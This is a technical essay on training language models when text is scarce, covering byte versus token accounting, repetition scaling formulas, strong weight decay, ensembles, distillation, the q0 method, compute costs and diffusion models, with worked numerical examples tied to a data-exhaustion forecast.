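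Byte counts also exaggerate the amount of some kinds of text. A Georgian letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so Georgian text looks larger than it is. Byte counts exaggerate the amount of code too, for which Hwang and colleagues' token model needed only 0.34 bits per byte, less than half the English figure. Such material should be counted separately in any estimate that relies heavily on it.

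### Using one unit throughout

The safest rule is to state the stock, the demand and the gain in bytes, or to count all three with one fixed tokenizer. A developer's token count should be converted to bytes using the average bytes per token of their tokenizer, measured on similar text.

A data-efficiency multiplier also depends on whether text is counted in tokens or bytes. Suppose a new method trains on 100 billion tokens averaging 6.09 bytes and matches a baseline trained on 200 billion tokens averaging 4.46 bytes. The multiplier is 2 in tokens but only about 1.5 in bytes, because the method used 609 gigabytes of text and the baseline used 892.

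Researchers can avoid the conversion by choosing a fixed set of bytes before they train. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) is a good template. Its two models, each with about 350 million parameters, train on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, with a learning-rate schedule based on bytes processed. They also predict the same stretches of text with the same preceding context. If the models had instead trained on the same number of tokens, the one with longer tokens would have processed more text.

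## What repeating the same text already gives

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again. Since this is already possible, a new method should get credit only for its improvement over repetition.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition by training more than 400 models with 10 million to nearly 9 billion parameters. The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and the most repetitive lasted 1,500 epochs. They used text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, for the main experiments. They always repeated the whole training set, in a new order each time, and made each smaller set a subset of the larger ones.

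Training on repeated text for about four epochs was nearly as good as training on fresh text. In the 8.7-billion-parameter comparison, four epochs on a quarter of the text raised the loss by only 0.5%. The researchers also trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens each and tested them on 19 language tasks. Average scores did not differ significantly up to about four epochs, then began to drop.

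That 0.5% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 17% in fresh text. The scaling law that the team fitted to one-epoch training on C4 gives a loss of about 2.19 for the one-epoch run, so 0.5% is about 0.011. Cutting that run's fresh text from 178 billion tokens to about 148 billion would raise the loss by the same amount. By this calculation, four epochs on the unique text were as useful as one epoch on about 3.3 times as much fresh text.

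### A formula for repeated tokens

Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each extra pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate with an exponential:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and $D'$ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant $R^{*}$ sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. The main fit gives $R^{*} = 15.4$, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the last.

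Take the developer with 100 million unique tokens and eight epochs. There are seven repetitions, so in millions of tokens

$$D' = 100 + 100 \times 15.4 \times \left(1 - e^{-7/15.4}\right) \approx 662$$

The model processes 800 million tokens but benefits as much as it would from 662 million fresh ones. The formula never gives more than the equivalent of 1.64 billion fresh tokens, however many epochs the developer adds.

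To predict a loss, the researchers replace $D$ with $D'$ in the Chinchilla formula. They also discount parameters beyond the optimal number for the unique text, using a similar expression with a constant of 5.3. This constant is smaller than the one for repeated tokens, so extra parameters lose value faster, and the formula favours more epochs over a larger model. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters and more epochs reached a lower loss than the model recommended by the original Chinchilla formula at the same compute.

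The runs do not determine $R^{*}$ very precisely. When the researchers discounted only repeated tokens and not parameters, $R^{*}$ fell to 2.9. This version explained 74% of the variation in the losses, compared with 78% for the main one. The table gives the effective data under each value, as a multiple of the unique text.

| Epochs | $R^{*} = 15.4$ | $R^{*} = 2.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
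| 4 | 3.73 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 6.62 | 3.65 |
| 16 | 10.58 | 3.90 |
| No limit | 16.39 | 3.92 |

The value of 3.3 calculated from the large four-epoch run lies between the two columns. At 16 epochs the columns differ by a factor of 2.7, although the predicted losses are closer because the first version also discounts parameters. Whether repetition alone can give a multiplier of 10 therefore depends heavily on the choice of fit.

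### When more epochs do harm

Under the formula, another epoch always helps at least slightly. But when Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million unique tokens with ordinary settings, the loss fell at first, then rose after too many epochs as the model overfitted the training text. Enlarging the model helped little. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

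Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the same thing in their own runs. A 146-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens did best at 59 epochs, and several models had a higher loss at 200 epochs before improving again. The team fitted their formula to 182 runs, leaving out most of the overfitted ones. They also fitted a formula in which the loss can rise to 296 runs, including runs where repetition was harmful, but dropped it because it overstated the value of repetition.

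They justified this by arguing that a developer can stop training before the loss rises, or use a smaller model. That is reasonable, but it means the flat end of the curve applies to a developer who stops at the right time. They also suspected that better regularization would keep the loss from rising, and Kim and colleagues later showed that much stronger weight decay does so.

The safe number of epochs depends on the training settings. With conventional weight decay and 100 million unique tokens, Xu and colleagues got the best results from 16 epochs at 140 million parameters, 8 epochs at 257 million and 32 epochs at 664 million. In the earlier study, a model almost the same size as the smallest of these did best at 59 epochs, though the text and settings were different. Diffusion language models can tolerate hundreds of epochs. Four epochs is well below all these limits.

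### Scarce text costs large models more

In the Chinchilla formula, scarce text raises the loss by the same amount for every model size. Xu and colleagues tested this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of unique text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they tuned the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay, and kept the best result.

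The cost of scarce text grew with model size. A small model can't absorb everything in even the smaller training set, so it gains little from a larger one. A large model has room to learn more, so it loses more when the text runs short. The researchers proposed a formula called SoftQ to describe this:

$$S = \frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}, \qquad L = E + S^{\alpha/\rho}$$

SoftQ has five fitted constants, as many as the Chinchilla formula, but it combines the shortages of parameters and text differently. It adds them and then raises the sum, $S$, to a power well below 1, so a change in one shortage has less effect when the other is already large. The constant $\rho$ controls how sharply the main limit shifts from model size to text. The idea behind SoftQ comes from a theory in which a model learns many separate skills, and either its size or its training text limits how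 many it can learn.

With $N$ and $U$ in billions, the fit to all 20 results is

$$L(N, U) = 0.306 + \left(\frac{39.3}{N^{0.796}} + \frac{92.4}{U^{0.697}}\right)^{0.179}$$

For the 72-million-parameter model, the sum in the brackets is 319 + 460 with 100 million tokens and 319 + 175 with 400 million. The losses are 3.60 and 3.34, a gap of 0.26. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the sums are 29 + 460 and 29 + 175, and the losses are 3.34 and 2.90, a gap of 0.44. The Chinchilla formula fitted to the same results gives a gap of 0.35 for both models, so it overstates how much scarce text raises the small model's loss and understates the effect for the large one.

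SoftQ also fits better overall. Its typical error on the 20 results was 0.008, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.023 for a version of Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. When the researchers fitted each formula to the three smaller training sets and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens, the typical errors were 0.006, 0.031 and 0.033, respectively. They also used SoftQ to estimate how much extra text would match the benefit of masking. Masking lowered the loss by about 0.03 in the largest models, so an error of SoftQ's typical size would not account for the whole gain.

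These results don't justify using SoftQ at trillions of tokens. Its constants change greatly between sets of experiments. Fitting it to Kim and colleagues' runs gives a loss floor of 2.44 instead of 0.31.

SoftQ contains no term for the number of epochs. It describes the best loss a developer can reach from $U$ unique tokens after choosing how often to repeat them, so the curve already includes the benefit of repetition. This can easily cause confusion, as it did when Xu and colleagues tried to fit the older repetition formula. They first fitted the Chinchilla part to their 20 results, all from repeated training, and then estimated $R^{*}$. The estimate was only 0.024, probably because the first step had already absorbed the benefit of repetition. At that value, any amount of repetition would be worth only 2% more text. With the original constants from C4, the same 20 results gave an $R^{*}$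 of 10.

### The allowance already in the forecast

The 2024 exhaustion forecast also accounts for repetition. Based on the earlier work, Villalobos and colleagues put the most that repetition can multiply a dataset's effective size at between 3 and 15 times. The two ends of this range probably come from the two fitted values of $R^{*}$, 2.9 and 15.4. The researchers lowered the upper end to 5 because reaching 15 would take a very large number of epochs, and developers typically use between one and four.

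The size of this allowance follows from the forecast's other figures. The indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues consider 10% to 40% of it good enough to use. With the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, 20% for quality and 3.9 for repetition, the effective stock is

$$510 \times 0.2 \times 3.9 \approx 400 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

which matches the forecast's own central figure. Only about 100 trillion of these are unique tokens, and repetition supplies the rest. If demand grows 2.4 times a year, removing the allowance would bring the exhaustion date forward by about a year and a half.

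The allowance for repetition is fairly generous. If $R^{*} = 15.4$, repeating the text gives a factor of 3.9 after just over four epochs and a factor of 5 after between five and six. If $R^{*} = 2.9$, a factor of 3.9 is close to the limit for any number of epochs, and a factor of 5 is impossible.

Suppose a new method repeats its text and has a multiplier of 8 against a baseline that reads its text once. The method has only 100 trillion unique tokens to work with, so the multiplier gives 800 trillion. This is twice the stock already in the forecast and gives a delay of about 0.8 years. Applying the 8 to the effective stock instead would give 3,200 trillion tokens and a delay of about 2.4 years, which is about a year and a half too long because it counts the repetition allowance twice.

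Muennighoff and colleagues found that a developer could replace up to half of the training text with Python code without lowering average scores on language tasks. They therefore suggested doubling a dataset with code and training on it for four epochs, which they expected to work as well as eight times the unique data. Applying that full factor of 8 to the forecast would repeat the same mistake, because the forecast already includes the factor of 4 from repetition and at most the factor of 2 from code is new.

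Repeating the same text can account for most of an apparent gain. The table shows Xu and colleagues' losses for three ways of training on the same 100 million unique tokens. For the last column, they also retuned the learning rate.

| Parameters | One epoch | Best number of epochs, ordinary weight decay | Best number of epochs, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 4.96 | 3.95 | 3.47 |
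| 257 million | 5.03 | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| 664 million | 5.02 | 3.82 | 3.37 |

At each size, about 70% of the total drop in loss comes from training for several epochs instead of one, with ordinary weight decay. A researcher who compared only the first and last columns would credit the new recipe with the whole drop. The one-epoch models are an especially weak baseline because, at the batch size used in these experiments, one pass over 100 million tokens is only about 380 training steps.

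If the new method and the baseline both train on their text only once, the multiplier includes no gain from repetition, and dividing it by 3.9 would be wrong. But the forecast assumes that developers will repeat their text, so someone still has to test whether the method keeps its advantage when both models train for about four epochs.

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by tuning the number of epochs in their baseline. Their multipliers, 2.29 for strong regularization and 5.17 for the full recipe, therefore measure the gain beyond what repetition gives. If their baseline repeats its text more often than the forecast assumes, these figures slightly understate the gain over what the forecast already includes.

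## Stronger regularization, ensembles and distillation

Repeating text stops helping once a model starts to memorize it. Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could perform if trained on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They mostly used old methods for limiting memorization. They shrank the weights more strongly during training (weight decay), averaged the predictions of several models, and trained a small model to imitate the average.

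Most of the experiments use 200 million tokens from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web text. The models have 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters, so these models are 15 to 140 times the usual size.

### Much stronger weight decay

In AdamW, the optimizer that Kim and colleagues used, weight decay pulls every weight $w$ towards zero at each training step:

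$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u$ is the update computed from the current batch of text, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The conventional value of $\lambda$, 0.1, goes back to GPT-3 in 2020.

One epoch over the 200 million tokens takes about 800 steps. With the ordinary settings for the 300-million-parameter model ($\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$), a change that one batch makes to a weight keeps about 92% of its size after an epoch. With the best settings Kim and colleagues found ($\eta = 0.003$, $\lambda = 1.6$), it keeps about 2%. These figures assume the peak learning rate, and the decay weakens as the rate falls later in training. Still, with the best settings, most of what the model learns from a single passage fades before it reads that passage again, while patterns that recur across many passages are reinforced repeatedly.

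The best weight decay depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs, so the researchers tuned all three together. They used a coarse grid, with steps of a factor of two for the epochs and weight decay and about three for the learning rate. From the best run so far, they tried one step up and one step down in each setting, moved to any run that did better, and stopped when no neighbouring run did. The table shows the results alongside the best epoch counts at ordinary weight decay, which Kim and colleagues list in the conference version of the paper.

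| Parameters | Best epochs at weight decay 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best epochs at that weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

The two larger models need 32 times the usual weight decay, and every model can then train for twice as many epochs. Settings tuned on a small model don't carry over to larger ones. Using the smallest model's weight decay of 0.8 at every size meant that the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew, and using its 16 epochs made the benefit of size level off much sooner.

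With strong weight decay, the loss falls more slowly than usual at first, then drops quickly near the end of training and finishes lower. Someone who saw only the start of a run could easily reject the setting.

With all three settings tuned, larger models did better at every step up to 1.4 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues fitted the losses as

$$L(N) = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. The gap to the limit of 3.43 roughly halves each time the model doubles in size. At 1.4 billion parameters the remaining gap is only about 0.035, so a single model of that size has little to gain from growing further. This is why the multiplier for the trained model, 2.09, is so close to the 2.29 at the limit.

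The standard recipe's loss of 3.75 comes from its best model, which had 600 million parameters and was trained with ordinary weight decay. It is not an extrapolated limit, because the larger standard model did worse and there was no falling curve to extend.

Xu and colleagues' results on 100 million tokens show the same benefit, which makes regularization the best-supported part of the recipe.

### Averaging the predictions of several models

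For each ensemble, Kim and colleagues trained $K$ models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text. For each position in a passage, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The ensemble averages the scores and then turns them into probabilities. If model $i$ gives token $v$ the probability $p_i(v)$, the ensemble's probability is

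$$p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(v)^{1/K}, \qquad Z = \sum_{v}\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(v)^{1/K}$$

Taking the negative logarithm at the correct token gives the ensemble's loss in terms of the members' losses:

$$L_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_i + \ln Z$$

A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary mean, so $Z$ is at most 1 and $\ln Z$ is zero or negative. The ensemble therefore does at least as well on every token as its members do on average, and it gains more when they disagree.

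Suppose three tokens are possible, and two models each give the correct one a probability of 0.5. The first model gives the two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric means of the two models' probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 so that they add up to 1 raises the correct token's probability to 0.56, and the loss on that token falls from 0.69 to 0.59.

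A single 300-million-parameter model with the best settings has a loss of 3.57. Ensembling $K$ such models lowers the loss toward 3.34 as $K$ grows, and the gap to that limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K$. By that rule, two models should reach about 3.46, while the fitted curve for single models gives about 3.51 for one 600-million-parameter model. An ensemble of three has a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single model would approach at infinite size.

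The best settings for an ensemble differ from those for a single model. In almost every case, Kim and colleagues got the lowest limit, meaning the loss an ensemble approaches as members are added, by doubling the single model's best number of epochs and halving its weight decay. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way overfits, and its loss rises from 3.57 to 3.71. But eight of them together reach 3.32, and the limit falls from 3.34 to 3.27. If the gap between an ensemble's loss and its limit shrinks exactly as $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of members, the two settings tie at about three members, and the overfitted models give a lower loss in larger ensembles.

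Ensembles also improve as their members get larger, so the full recipe's estimated limit of 3.17 is for infinitely many models of infinite size. Very small members are a poor choice because even an infinite ensemble of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than the limit for a single model.

### Why several models beat one larger model

Part of the explanation is that averaging reduces the errors that come from each training run's random starting point and text order. Averaging $K$ independent errors divides their variance by $K$, which fits the $1/K$ pattern. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, so these set the limit. A larger model trained once has only one starting point and one text order, so it keeps both kinds of error.

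Kim and colleagues favour a more specific account from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2023). It applies to multi-view data, in which several features each predict the right answer. For example, the name at the end of a sentence in a news story might be predictable from the verb before it and also from a headline several paragraphs earlier. A model that has learned to use one of these clues already gets most of its training examples right, so further training does little to teach it the other. A second model with different initial weights may learn the other clue first. Together, the two models can predict the name in new passages that contain only one of the clues.

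One experiment supports the idea that the models have to learn separately. The researchers trained ten models jointly to minimize the error of their averaged output. This improved on a single model by only 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the eight separately trained models above. The researchers expect the same problem with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks but learn in a single run.

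Other results fit both accounts. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the text gave most of the benefit, and changing the order helped more. Overfitted members make better ensembles, which could be because each has learned more of its own clues or because each has more random error for the average to remove. None of these experiments examined the models' internals to find which clues they used, so the multi-view account remains plausible but unproven for language.

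### Putting the gain into one small model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of its members. Averaging the models' weights into a single model would avoid this, but it fails for models trained from scratch. Such averages scored about 24% on SciQ, no better than guessing among its four choices. Separate training runs arrange the weights differently, so averaging them usually produces a bad model.

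Distillation works much better. Kim and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. They trained eight 300-million-parameter models on the 200 million tokens, using the settings that suit ensembles.
2. They had the models generate 10 billion tokens of text without any prompt. Sampling from each model separately gave better students than sampling from their average.
3. They trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture with nine batches of generated text for every batch of real text, until it had read the real text 16 times.

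The new model, called the student, reached a loss of 3.36. A single model of the same size had reached 3.57 and the ensemble 3.32, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement while needing an eighth of the compute to run. It averaged 62.2% on the researchers' three benchmarks, compared with 60.7% for the regularized model of 1.4 billion parameters. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

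The student was trained on 33.4 billion tokens, but all the human text behind them was the same 200 million tokens, because its teachers were trained only on those. The generated text therefore adds nothing to the count of unique human tokens in an exhaustion forecast. It would add to that count if the teachers had been trained on a larger collection.

In self-distillation, a single model serves as the teacher for another model of the same size. A teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.44 when half of the student's batches were real text and half were generated. With three generated batches for every real one, the student's loss fell to 3.43. When the teacher was the best single model, which had a loss of 3.57, the student's loss was 3.44, so the result doesn't depend on an overfitted teacher.

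This is surprising because the generated text contains only information that was already in the real text or in the random choices of training. When the student trained on generated text alone, it did much worse than its teacher, at 4.07. In Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, the student learns its own clues from the real text and its teacher's clues from the generated text, which makes it something like an ensemble of two. The student also needed only the ordinary weight decay of 0.1. This suggests that the generated text itself prevents memorization, probably because the student sees much more varied text between repeats of a passage.

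### Continued training on mathematical text

The researchers obtained the multiplier of 17.5 on mathematical text with Meta's Llama 3.2. They trained eight copies of it further, each for four passes over the 4 billion tokens. Repeating the data raised the average score only from 34.5% to 35.8%, and stronger weight decay did not help, but combining the copies added almost 5 points.

This gain takes unusually little compute. An ensemble of four copies still scored 40.4%, above the 39.2% of the model trained on 73 billion tokens. Four copies that each read 4 billion tokens four times process 64 billion tokens in total, so training them takes slightly less compute than the run they beat. Averaging the copies' weights also works, because they all start from the same trained model. The average of four copies scored 41.0% and the average of eight scored 41.3%, both slightly better than the corresponding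 ensembles, and an averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy.

The saving applies only to the mathematical text. The comparison doesn't count the vast amount of general text that Llama 3.2 had already trained on. The abstract of the first version included the claim of 17.5 times the data efficiency. Kim and colleagues left that claim out of the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but kept the multiplier of 5.17.

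### How q0 produces a larger ensemble

Training every member of an ensemble from scratch uses much of the compute to relearn the same basics. The q0 method from Mandal and colleagues instead saves many models from each training run. In their main experiment, they train a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in two separate runs of 128 epochs each.

Each run follows a cyclic schedule of 64 cycles, each two epochs long. The learning rate is high at the start of a cycle, so the model moves far from its previous state. The rate then falls steadily to 8% of its peak while the weight decay rises from 70% to 100% of its own peak, and the model settles into a new state. At the end of each cycle, the program saves a copy of the model, adds a little random noise to the weights, and starts the next cycle. The two runs produce 128 saved copies.

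**Chain distillation.** From the ninth cycle on, each copy learns partly from the copy before it. The training loss is

$$0.55\,L_{\text{text}} + 0.45\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{previous}} \,\|\, p_{\text{current}})$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss on the text, together with a smaller term for predicting one token further ahead. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current copy's probabilities are from those of the previous copy. The temperature $T$, set to 1.2, flattens both sets of probabilities slightly, so that the less likely tokens count for more. The text shows only which token came next, while the previous copy's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable.

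**Learned weights.** Each copy gets a weight in the final average. A short calculation chooses the weights $w_i$ to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F}\ln\left(\sum_{i} w_i\,p_{i,t}\right)$$

where $F$ is a small set of tokens kept out of training and $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that copy $i$ gave to the correct token at position $t$. Because the copies are combined inside the logarithm, a mediocre copy can earn a large weight if it does well where the others fail. When the researchers allowed only eight copies, this method and a simple choice of the eight with the lowest individual losses had just two in common, and the learned weights gave a better ensemble.

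After 256 total epochs, q0's loss is 3.003 with chain distillation and 3.028 without it. That difference is more than half of q0's advantage over the plain ensemble of eight models with the same total number of epochs. Distillation makes successive copies more alike, but each copy improves enough to make up for the lost variety.

Mandal and colleagues estimate that q0 matches the plain ensemble after about 56 epochs, or 67 if limited to eight copies. The 4.6-fold saving in epochs is probably nearer 2.6-fold in compute, because q0 uses more compute per epoch. In q0, ten of the model's 30 layers process each token five times, which makes 70 layer passes per token instead of 30. The plain ensemble repeats these layers only in the second half of training. The teacher also has to process the text.

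Going from 256 to 960 epochs lowered the loss by only another 0.016. The 960-epoch setup used five separate training runs and saved 480 copies of the model. With smaller budgets, fewer runs are better because each one needs time to warm up. A single run was best up to about 128 epochs, and two were best up to about 256. Beyond three runs, the differences in loss were around 0.001.

The results for four epochs matter most for a forecast that already assumes about that much repetition. One model trained normally reached a loss of 3.365. Splitting the budget between two models gave 3.501, and training four models for one epoch each gave 3.687, so a plain ensemble does worse than a single model when the budget is this small. Training one model for three epochs and saving four copies during the last gave 3.326. On the nanochat curve, this raises the multiplier from about 4.0 to 4.5, a gain of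 roughly 12% for almost no extra training compute, but the developer then has to run four models.

### The compute bill

At six operations per parameter per token, the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters that each read 200 million tokens 16 times, needs

$$5 \times 6 \times (1.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.2 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{20}$$

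operations. The 16 epochs follow from the rule of doubling the best number for a single model. One compute-optimal pass over the same tokens, with a 10-million-parameter model, would need $1.2 \times 10^{16}$, about 11,000 times less.

That pass would also give a much worse model than the standard recipe. The 600-million-parameter baseline with a loss of 3.75 uses 240 times as much compute as the compute-optimal pass, so the five-model ensemble uses about 47 times as much as the baseline it beats. The table compares the trained systems. For the entries marked "about", the conversion between loss and multiplier assumes a loss floor of 1.93 and an exponent of 0.235. The compute figures for the distilled models include training their teachers and generating the text.

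| System, trained on 200 million unique tokens | Loss | Multiplier | Parameters used per prediction | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 600 million parameters | 3.75 | 1 | 0.6 billion | $2.9 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Regularized, 300 million | 3.57 | about 1.6 | 0.3 billion | $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Regularized, 1.4 billion | about 3.46 | 2.09 | 1.4 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ |
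| Self-distilled, 300 million | 3.43 | about 2.3 | 0.3 billion | $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Distilled from eight models, 300 million | 3.36 | about 2.8 | 0.3 billion | $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Ensemble of eight, 300 million each | 3.32 | about 3.2 | 2.4 billion | $9.2 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Ensemble of five, 1.4 billion each | about 3.26 | 3.75 | 7 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ |

The first doubling of effective data takes less than five times the baseline's compute, but raising the multiplier from 2.09 to 3.75 takes another tenfold increase. The distilled model takes more compute to train than its eight teachers do together, though a developer who runs it heavily would soon recover the difference through lower inference compute.

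These methods make sense only when no more text is available. If the developer could find another 550 million tokens, the standard recipe would match the five-model ensemble with about a twelfth of the compute, assuming that four epochs and 600 million parameters remained suitable. The table also leaves out the compute used for tuning. Confirming one set of weight decay, learning rate and epoch count usually takes at least seven runs, and Kim and colleagues did this separately for each model size and amount of text.

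q0 uses even more compute. By the same rule, 256 epochs on 100 million tokens take $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and the repeated layers and the teacher roughly triple that. The total is more than 250,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal pass over the same text. For the 960-epoch run, the ratio is about a million. The lowest loss also came from running all 128 saved copies for every prediction, although 16 did almost as well. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the copies into one model but did not try it.

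### Whether the gain persists with more text

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. At these three sizes and the original one, they estimate that the combined recipe has a multiplier above 5 over the standard recipe and above 2 over strong regularization alone. When the model and the text grew together, at about 0.75 parameters per token, the best weight decay stayed around 0.8 and the best number of epochs around 16. These results are good evidence that the gain doesn't fade quickly within this range.

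The range of token counts is narrow, however, and the estimates at its upper end are weaker. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had 7 parameters per token at 200 million tokens but less than one at 1.6 billion. The estimated limits for very large models are therefore extrapolated further from the models the researchers trained. The baseline is the loss of the best standard model they trained, with no extrapolation. At 1.6 billion tokens, a larger standard model might well have done better, which would lower the multiplier.

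The 1.4-billion-parameter model has only 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model has 24, and this may also have hurt the baseline. The researchers noticed this oddity late in the project and think it is a minor problem, because strong weight decay seems to correct for it. But the baseline doesn't have strong weight decay, so a better-shaped model could still narrow the gap. The researchers expect a better architecture to help all their recipes.

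The prediction that the multiplier stays constant at larger amounts of text assumes that the recipes' fitted curves have the same exponent and floor, but the fitted values are only similar. Kim and colleagues argue that the floors should be equal because every recipe should reach the true unpredictability of text given unlimited text and compute, but this argument doesn't apply to the exponents.

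Small differences in the exponents can change the multiplier substantially over a long extrapolation. Suppose the multiplier is 5.17 at 200 million tokens and the floors are equal. The fitted exponents range from 0.23 to 0.24. If the baseline's exponent is 0.24 and the new recipe's is 0.23, the multiplier falls to about 3.2 at Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. If the exponents are swapped, it rises to about 8.4.

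The 0.07 spread among the fitted floors is a bigger problem. With a shared floor of 1.93 and an exponent of 0.235, the loss above the floor at 15 trillion tokens would be about 0.130 for the standard recipe and 0.089 for the combined one. This difference of 0.04 is smaller than the spread, so the curves are compatible with either a large gain at that scale or none. Kim and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and advise treating the limits as rough estimates.

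Mandal and colleagues trained a plain ensemble with different text, a different optimizer and a different model, and their result offers some independent support for averaging models. But they used only 100 million tokens, so it is evidence of the gain only for small training sets.

Even if the multiplier stayed constant as the amount of text grew, models would have to grow with the text to achieve it. The gain comes from models with more than about one parameter per token, while developers normally use at least 20 tokens per parameter. Scaling the five-model ensemble to 15 trillion tokens in the same proportions would take five models of 105 trillion parameters each and about $7.6 \times 10^{29}$ operations. That is about 11,000 times the $6.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations needed for a compute-optimal pass over the same text. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will take almost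 seven years to grow that much.

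## Changing the training objective

The methods described so far mostly train models to predict the next token. Diffusion language models instead learn to restore tokens hidden at random positions, a task called masked diffusion. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both report that diffusion models overtake next-token models when text is scarce.

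### One sentence, two tasks

Take the sentence "The ferry leaves the island at dawn" and treat each word as one token. A next-token model, also called autoregressive, gets seven predictions from it, counting the first word, which it has to guess without any context. Each prediction uses only the words to the left, so the seven tasks are the same in every epoch. A diffusion model gets a newly masked copy each time:

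| Epoch | What the model reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ___ leaves the ___ at dawn | ferry, island |
| 2 | The ferry ___ the island at ___ | leaves, dawn |
| 3 | ___ ___ leaves ___ island ___ ___ | The, ferry, the, at, dawn |

In the first epoch, the words to the right of "ferry" help the model guess it. When the model predicts a word, each of the other six may be visible or hidden, so the seven-word sentence contains 7 × 2⁶ = 448 different prediction tasks. Many of them teach almost the same thing, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. But the training passages in both studies were about 2,000 tokens long, and at that length a model is almost never given exactly the same task twice.

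The diffusion loss for a passage $x$ is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{r,\tilde{x}}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i \in M}\ln p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

The training algorithm draws a masking rate $r$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with that probability to make the masked copy $\tilde{x}$, and adds up the errors on the hidden tokens $M$. It then divides the sum by $r$ to compensate for the small number of predictions in a lightly masked passage.

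This variety makes learning slower. On average, only half of the tokens in a passage contribute to the loss, while a next-token model learns from all of them. A diffusion model also has to handle every possible order of prediction instead of specializing in one. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest both as reasons diffusion needs so much more compute.

### The 2025 claims

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 next-token models and 100 diffusion models on C4, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, 25 to 100 million unique tokens and up to 800 epochs. The diffusion models did worse than the next-token models on small compute budgets but better on large ones. With 100 million unique tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. After one compute-optimal epoch, diffusion had a much higher loss than next-token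 prediction, at 10.65 against 7.07.

They also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' repetition formula to both kinds of model. The constant $R^{*}$ was about 500 for diffusion and 31 for next-token prediction, and they concluded that diffusion models can repeat text for about 100 epochs with almost no loss of value. $R^{*}$ compares repeated text with fresh text for the same kind of model, and a diffusion model learns less from fresh text than a next-token model does, so the result does not mean that diffusion is 100 times as data-efficient.

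The compute at which diffusion catches up depends on the number of unique tokens $U$. Their fit, with compute in operations, works out to

$$C_{\text{crit}} \approx 192\,U^{2.174}$$

For 100 million tokens, the crossover comes at about $4.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 16,000 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass over the same text. This ratio rises as the training set grows, because the compute-optimal budget grows only as $U^{2}$ and the crossover grows faster. At Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 120,000 times the compute-optimal budget. That figure extrapolates the fit to 150,000 times as much text, so only the direction of the trend deserves much weight.

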